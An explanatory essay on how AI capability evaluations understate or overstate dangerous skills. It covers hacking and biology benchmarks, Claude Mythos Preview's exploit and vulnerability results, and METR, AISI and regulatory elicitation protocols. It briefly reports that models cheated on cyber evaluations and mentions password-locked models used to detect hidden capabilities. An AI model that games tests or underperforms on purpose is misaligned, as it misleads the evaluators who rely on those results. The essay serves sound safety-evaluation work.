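| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Larger budgets raised scores on the two coding benchmarks only a little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI reports that scores on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but models still gained almost nothing from a much larger one. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

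Some of these gains may exaggerate what the models could do in practice. In half of the runs on the five benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. In real use, nobody tells a model that its answer to an unsolved question is wrong. The feedback is more realistic in hacking, where an intruder usually finds out whether an attack has worked. Cheating can also inflate hacking scores. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

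### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. This time sceptics suspected that the reported results overstated the model's ability and owed much to the setup and the money behind it. Whether they were right differs between finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, and writing exploits, which are working methods of taking advantage of those flaws.

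For exploits, the evidence suggests that the main limit was the model rather than its harness. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. A better harness can't easily explain a difference that large between two runs of the same experiment.

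Outside tests showed a smaller but clear advance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports ten attempts by each model at the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, in three of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

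*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploits. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It also explains that some people had seen no advantage over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they were comparing it with an early version of Mythos Preview, or using benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum.

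The model's contribution to the search for vulnerabilities is harder to measure, because spending rose at the same time. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

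Anthropic's best-known find, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, shows how much searching it can take to find one. Carlini and colleagues report that it came from one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and also found several dozen other flaws. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools were very good at finding flaws. That seems fair for curl, but a program with few flaws left is a poor test of how much better a new scanner is.

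One of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to holding effort constant. Each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, and Mythos Preview produced 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which neither older model did. This suggests Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws, although the models' runs may have differed in cost and in the number of tokens used.

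### Telling the model where to look

Stanislav Fort works at AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), he argued that a company's advantage lies in the whole system, not the model. He took the functions, or small units of code, that contained two flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave them to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

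Every function in this first test had a flaw, so a model that called all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. After a reader pointed this out, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. Only one model recognised all three times that the function was now safe. Three reported a vulnerability every time, so their verdicts did not distinguish the repaired code from the flawed code.

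Such errors matter much more in a search. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions is flawed. A model that always recognises the flawed function but wrongly flags one in ten of the others will raise about 1,000 false alarms along with the real one. Someone who gives the model the flawed function has already ruled out the other 9,999. The test then measures whether the model can explain a flaw that a person has located, which is useful but much easier than finding the flaw.

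In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, measured the effect of narrowing the search. It gave five models either the whole file containing a flaw or only the relevant function, with eight runs per condition. The table shows, for three of the models, how many runs reported the right flaw as the main finding and explained at least part of how it worked.

| Model | OpenBSD, file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, file | FreeBSD, function |
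|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the whole file was a large hint, since an operating system has thousands of files. GPT-5.4 succeeded twice on FreeBSD when given the whole file, so Semgrep's conclusion that none of the models could find the flaws without "extremely revealing hints" is too strong in that case. Eight runs are also too few to rule out occasional success. A model that finds a flaw in one run out of 20 would miss it in all eight about two-thirds of the time. Semgrep didn't run Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so its results show how much hints help but not how far ahead Mythos Preview was.

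Anthropic's harness also narrowed the search. It had Claude rate every file for how likely it was to contain a flaw, then started separate runs on the most promising ones. But Claude had to work out where to look, whereas Fort already knew where the flaws were in his test. A harness that narrows the search without being given the answer is legitimate help, and Fort may be right that inexpensive models could do well with one. He later reported in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that his company's system had searched FreeBSD after Anthropic and found three more vulnerabilities. This is much better evidence than his test on isolated functions, because the system had to do the searching. But it comes from a competitor, and the system found different flaws, so the result isn't a direct comparison with Mythos Preview.

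An automatic check can also remove false alarms. Carlini and colleagues used a crash detector for memory errors and had no false alarms when they searched the video software FFmpeg. People have to judge reports of other kinds of flaw. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* complains that Anthropic never disclosed how often Mythos Preview flagged sound code. Anthropic reported that contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model for 89% of 198 reports, but this doesn't answer the complaint because it doesn't show how many reports were discarded before the contractors saw them.

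### Knowledge and hands in biology

Biology tests can instead make a model look more dangerous than it is in practice. METR (2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such a model therefore doesn't seem to lack written knowledge. But someone still has to do the laboratory work, which a question-and-answer test doesn't measure.

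*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. A random half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time. Completion rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, a difference well within chance.

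Those rates amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13%, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant. The results for individual steps look slightly more favourable to AI. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps. The same people attempted all the steps, so the results weren't independent. If they had been, and AI had no real effect, a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 7,000 trials. Active Site describes the pattern only as a positive trend that wasn't statistically significant.

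*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on tasks done at a computer, novices with AI outperformed novices who had only the internet, and even experts. Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that practical skill is a larger obstacle for novices than knowledge. The two studies used different people and tasks, though, so the comparison is rough.

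Difficulty with visual information could also be part of the obstacle. A novice who doesn't know what a healthy cell culture looks like may describe it badly, and a model given a photograph may misread it. Comparing people with and without AI can't show whether a failure came from a bad description, a misread photograph or poor manual skill. A better experiment would vary whether the model could see the bench, and would include trained laboratory workers as well as novices. They already have the practical skill, so the novices' results may be a poor guide to how much AI would help trained workers.

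### Have the gaps grown?

METR (2024) built agents on successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and tested them on a mix of moderately easy tasks. OpenAI's post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from ordinary text, raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own changes to the prompts and tools produced smaller gains that weren't statistically significant.

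In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements and measured each by how much more computing power the original training would have needed to achieve the same gain. They found that some improvements matched the gain from using 5 to 20 times as much training compute, yet cost less than 1% as much as the training itself.

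The gains in the hacking tests were often larger than those METR found. GPT-4 Turbo gained 80 points on the buffer overflow tests and 23 on the harder memory tests, with 20 attempts in each condition. GPT-4o gained 42 points on the school-level puzzles, even though it had fewer attempts with the better harness. But METR started with agents that already worked reasonably well. Meta's test had stopped the model from running the program, and the original puzzle harness had hidden most of the history. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends as much on how restrictive the first test was as on the model.

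Missing basic equipment probably lowers test results less than it used to, since testers now routinely let models reason, run code and keep a history. METR's later comparison found no significant advantage for commercial coding harnesses, and Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with a simple harness. However, this trend is inferred from separate studies. Tests with the wrong harness can still greatly understate what a new model can do, as GPT-6 Astra showed when it gained 36 points or more on ARC-AGI-3 with a different one.

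Tests with small computing budgets now understate models' capabilities by more than they used to. Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed hacking test results much, because models got lost or stuck. AISI found that newer models make much better use of extra tokens. For models released over the year before its July 2026 analysis, the length of task the best ones could complete grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks and, on most benchmarks, solved them more reliably.

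On any fixed set of tasks, though, the gap eventually closes again as models improve enough to succeed within the smaller budget. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed each of the six longest tasks in AISI's suite on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. On the simulated corporate network, by contrast, no model AISI tested finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

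## What must a negative result show before it counts as evidence of safety?

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 60 times and fails every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. At p = 5% that chance is 4.6%, so the testers can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%. For n failures in a row, the upper limit at that confidence level is roughly 3/n, so 300 failures lower it to 1%.

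Whether 5% is low enough depends on the threat. An attacker who succeeds 5% of the time and can try 100 times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. A plan with dozens of steps that must all succeed would almost certainly fail if each step had a 5% success rate. METR (2024) uses average success rates in its example protocol for testing autonomous AI systems because most of its tasks are routine jobs that such a system would have to do reliably.

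The limit also applies only to the configuration tested, meaning one version of the model with one prompt, harness and computing budget. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, usually failed the buffer overflow tests with Meta's prompt but usually passed them with Naptime. Thousands more attempts with Meta's prompt would have given a more precise failure rate, but not an estimate of what the model could do with Naptime, because it would still have lacked tools such as a debugger.

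In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 evaluations of six models with and without a harness. The tests covered behaviour such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), not dangerous capabilities, but the statistical problem is the same. One harness split each question among several calls to the model and combined the answers, often losing the multiple-choice options. On the same sycophancy questions, this harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Someone who had tested only the bare models could not have predicted whether each score would rise or fall.

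### Sorting the failures

Testers therefore have to search for better configurations before they can treat a failure as evidence about the model. METR's guidelines for capability elicitation give a procedure for this search. Testers start with separate sets of tasks for development and for the final test. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it at least a chain of thought, a command line and a way to handle tasks too long for its context window. If they have several versions of the model or harness, they use the best one. Then they run the development tasks, read the transcripts and sort the failures.

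| METR's category | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix it on the development tasks |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and leave what remains |

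A failure is spurious if a small amount of training, a better harness or a bug fix would remove it on nearly any set of tasks. For bad habits, METR adds that an attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct the mistake.

METR counts a failure as "real" even if a better harness would fix it, provided that building the harness would take a lot of work, so a "real" failure doesn't necessarily show a lack of competence. One of METR's examples is the difficulty of compressing a long history into the context window. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem on ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI changed two settings. A tester who didn't know about those settings could have followed METR's guidelines and still recorded Sol's failures as real. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and says that it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the categories behave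 as expected.

The testers keep fixing failures and rerunning the development tasks. They may stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and either addressed every major type of failure, or addressed the five most important and found new types appearing in their place. They run the final tasks only after that. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to check that each remaining failure has an explanation and that the testers did not ignore a problem they had already seen.

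If the model often fails on easy tasks, the elicitation was probably poor. If it does much better on the development tasks than on the final ones, the fixes may work only on the tasks used to develop them. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, to check whether it recovers a skill that researchers know is there.

METR asks testers to declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. A commenter quoted in *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* objects that no set of tests could show what a model will be unable to do under every elicitation technique people may later invent. That is true, but the declaration says only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain, and a second team can check this by trying to produce one.

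### Keeping some tasks back

Government testing bodies have adopted much of this method. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out good practice agreed among ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union. It recommends dividing a benchmark into a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final reported result. It calls tuning on the items used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

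Holding tasks back makes the result more trustworthy but less precise. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, perhaps 25 would remain for the final test. If the model fails all 25, the 95% upper limit on its success rate across such tasks is about 11%, compared with about 3% if it had failed 100. Running each of the 25 tasks ten times would reduce the effect of luck on those tasks but provide little information about other kinds of tasks. The Network therefore treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items matters more.

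It also warns that a company hosting a model may serve a degraded version, for example one with less precise weights or a faulty prompt template. Testers can catch this by comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores. Without this check, they may report a degraded copy's failure as the model's own.

### How much effort, and whose?

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes a checklist for the institute's own teams. Before the main experiment, researchers choose a baseline for measuring improvement, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a pilot study. They also check that no answers have leaked from the tuning data into the test. During elicitation, they look for glaring failures, make sure the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. They record what worked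 and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat failed approaches.

AISI also uses elicitation to model the people who might misuse a system. They differ in their ability to build a harness, their knowledge of the subject and the amount of computing they can pay for. The test should reflect these differences, as two thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrate. One concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The other concerns novel weapons and a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. A test for the first threat could give the model ordinary tools, simple prompts and many attempts. A test for the second should also include custom software and, if the team might steal the weights, fine-tuning.

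METR's protocol sets a practical limit on elicitation of around a month and a few million dollars. METR argues that if a developer's own team can't draw out much greater capabilities in a month, this is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will without a large effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and progress elsewhere may make elicitation easier later. METR also allowed agents a computing budget of at least twice what a person's labour would cost, partly because agents in 2024 made poor use of much more. AISI's hacking tests show that newer models do make use of larger budgets, so the protocol's computing budget now needs to be higher.

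### A margin for what the testers missed

Since no team tries everything, METR recommends raising the measured score before comparing it with a danger threshold. Its protocol groups tasks by how long they take a person, with tasks in each group about four times as long as those in the last. The sum of the model's success rates across the groups is its level L, and its time horizon is 4ᴸ minutes. The following results are invented.

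| Time the task takes a person | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% |
| 4–16 minutes | 90% |
| 16–64 minutes | 70% |
| 1–4 hours | 30% |
| 4–16 hours | 10% |

The rates add up to L = 3.0, which gives a horizon of 4³ = 64 minutes. Suppose the developer requires stronger safeguards at two hours. If the 95% confidence interval for L runs from 2.8 to 3.2, its upper end corresponds to 84 minutes, which is still below the threshold. But that interval covers only chance variation in the configuration tested. If the developer assumes that better elicitation could add half a level, the horizon becomes 4³·⁵ = 128 minutes, and the model needs the stronger safeguards.

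The decision in this example depends entirely on the extra half-level, so the developer should have a reason for choosing it. METR's experiment with GPT-4 is one source of evidence. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, and METR's own improvements to the agent raised it to 38%. Adding the 8 points from METR's improvements to each of the four rates below 100% would bring the horizon to about 100 minutes. Adding 26 points, METR's estimate for the post-training, and capping each rate at 100% would bring it to 217 minutes. A small margin is therefore easier to defend for a model that has already been trained well as an agent.

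Even then, 8 points would be a weak basis for an estimate, because the gain was not statistically significant, the tasks mostly didn't test dangerous skills, and METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how far off such an estimate can be when the first harness discards something the model needs.

Developers could also check their past margins by asking a second team to improve on the original result, or by comparing old forecasts with what the model later did. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel suggest expressing expected improvements as a multiplier on training compute. If new tools are expected to help as much as five times the training compute would, the developer can estimate what a model trained with that much compute would score. Eli and Joel say their writeup contains a lot of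 guesswork.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the score. METR says that moving from 95% to 99% statistical confidence matters little, because most of the doubt is about whether the threshold is in the right place. In 2024 it was unwilling to defend a full set of thresholds. It offered only a very conservative one, which was that a substantial risk of catastrophe from autonomous systems was unlikely if the measured horizon was under an hour. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, but that many of these assumptions can't yet be justified well.

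### What companies and laws require

Companies describe in their safety frameworks how they will test for catastrophic risks and respond to the results. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, comes closest to METR's view of elicitation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the framework, in which the company treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes both automated tests that the company can run often and occasional expert-led "deep dives".

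Anthropic has moved away from fixing its tests in advance. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025, let the company deploy a model under its standard safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds, but didn't quantify that margin. In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic says it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead promises a Risk Report every three to six months with its evaluations, results and reasoning. If a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk, Anthropic must obtain a full external review from reviewers who know how such evaluations can mislead.

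*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds. Stelling and colleagues say that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and they criticise phrases such as "may consider" that let a company decide later what it has promised.

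These scores measure written commitments, so a company could test more or less carefully than its framework requires. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* dates to February 2026. Leaving the choice of evaluations open allows the kind of discretion that Stelling and colleagues object to, although the regular reports give outsiders more to examine afterwards.

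The law makes some of this binding. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results under test conditions hold in the real world, so a hacking test that withholds tools any attacker would have should not qualify. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A vague framework is harder to violate, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

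### GPT-5.6 as a test case

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but reports that none of them reaches the High threshold in AI self-improvement. This last finding is negative, so it depends heavily on how well OpenAI elicited the models. Weak elicitation can't undermine the two High findings, though it could hide that a model had reached the next level, Critical.

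In the card for the preview release, OpenAI replaces a single score with a curve of performance against reasoning effort. This meets one of the protocols' requirements, because a curve that is still rising at the highest setting is a sign that a larger budget would achieve more. But METR and AISI also ask testers to vary the prompts, the tools and the harness, and a curve over effort doesn't show the effects of those changes. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's worst score with one harness was far above its best score with the other.

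Such a gap would be easy to miss in the self-improvement category, since research projects take days or months and a model has to remember what it has tried. By METR's standard, the negative finding would be strong evidence if OpenAI explained each failed run, listed the fixes it attempted, and stated that its staff knew no easy way to do much better.

### When an old model's failure becomes a failure of "AI"

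Academic papers also report what AI can't do, and policymakers may rely on them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among full texts on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclose whether reasoning was switched on. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether a model failed with or without reasoning, its equivalent of pen and paper.

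They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the evaluation, using an index of general capability. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. They had to estimate the evaluation date for most papers. Among the 746 that stated a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

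Testing an old model, using a cheap version of it, turning off reasoning and withholding tools can each lower performance, and Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how these losses might multiply. If nine such factors each preserve 95% of a system's capability, together they preserve 0.95⁹, or 63%. If each preserves 90%, the result is 39%. Using figures from published comparisons, mostly of coding, Gringras and Salahshoor get about 12%.

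That last figure is not a reliable estimate of the effect of poor testing. It assumes that the nine losses are independent, but more computing time may partly make up for a worse harness. Gringras and Salahshoor also acknowledge that four of the factors reflect a change of model as well as the condition named. The factor for tools, 0.69, compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, and the one for the harness, 0.53, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The four affected factors multiply to 0.29, which is more than half of the total loss on a logarithmic scale. The illustration shows that small losses can add up to a large one, but it doesn't measure how much any paper underestimated AI. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun old studies on newer models to see which conclusions would change.

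One proposed 13-item checklist asks authors to report the model version and how they elicited its capabilities. *STREAM*, a standard developed with 23 experts, asks for similar details about chemical and biological tests in companies' model reports. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adds a protocol for registering an evaluation before running it. Registration is especially useful for negative results because it fixes the aids and the criteria for failure before anyone knows which choice would produce a reassuring score. These standards let readers see when a test was weak, though they don't strengthen the test itself.

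### Is testing at full strength too pessimistic?

Eliciting everything a model can do may exaggerate the danger, because most criminals don't have a team of engineers and a month to spend on a harness. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should measure how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model could do very well on a virology test and add little to what a determined person can find online. METR's guidelines can also inflate scores. As METR acknowledges, testers may wrongly classify a failure as spurious, and they might then count the run as a success.

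Another objection is cost. METR considered it reasonable to spend up to $2 million per evaluation, or $20 million a year for a developer running ten, but said that much higher costs might become a significant expense for the smallest frontier companies. Independent testers have far less money, and the International Network says it is still an open question which of its recommendations they should prioritize.

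The choice between the two kinds of test should depend on the claim. A developer who claims that a model can't help with an attack needs to test it with the strongest elicitation that a plausible attacker could manage, because one overlooked method is enough to make the claim false. A claim about how much the model would help a typical novice requires a study with novices. Such a study has its own elicitation gap, because the participants' skill with the model limits what they get out of it, and the result may not hold for more practised users or next year's tools. A study with too few participants can also miss a real effect, as may have happened in the laboratory trial with novices.

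Developers can also save money by testing in stages. If a cheap test shows the dangerous capability, they can apply the safeguards without paying for a month of elicitation. They need the expensive work when the cheap test is negative and they want to rely on that result. METR similarly recommends setting the first threshold low and, when a model crosses it, pausing and running better tests before taking costly measures against a risk that may not exist. It warns that a company under commercial pressure could be tempted to design the new tests to give the answer it wants.
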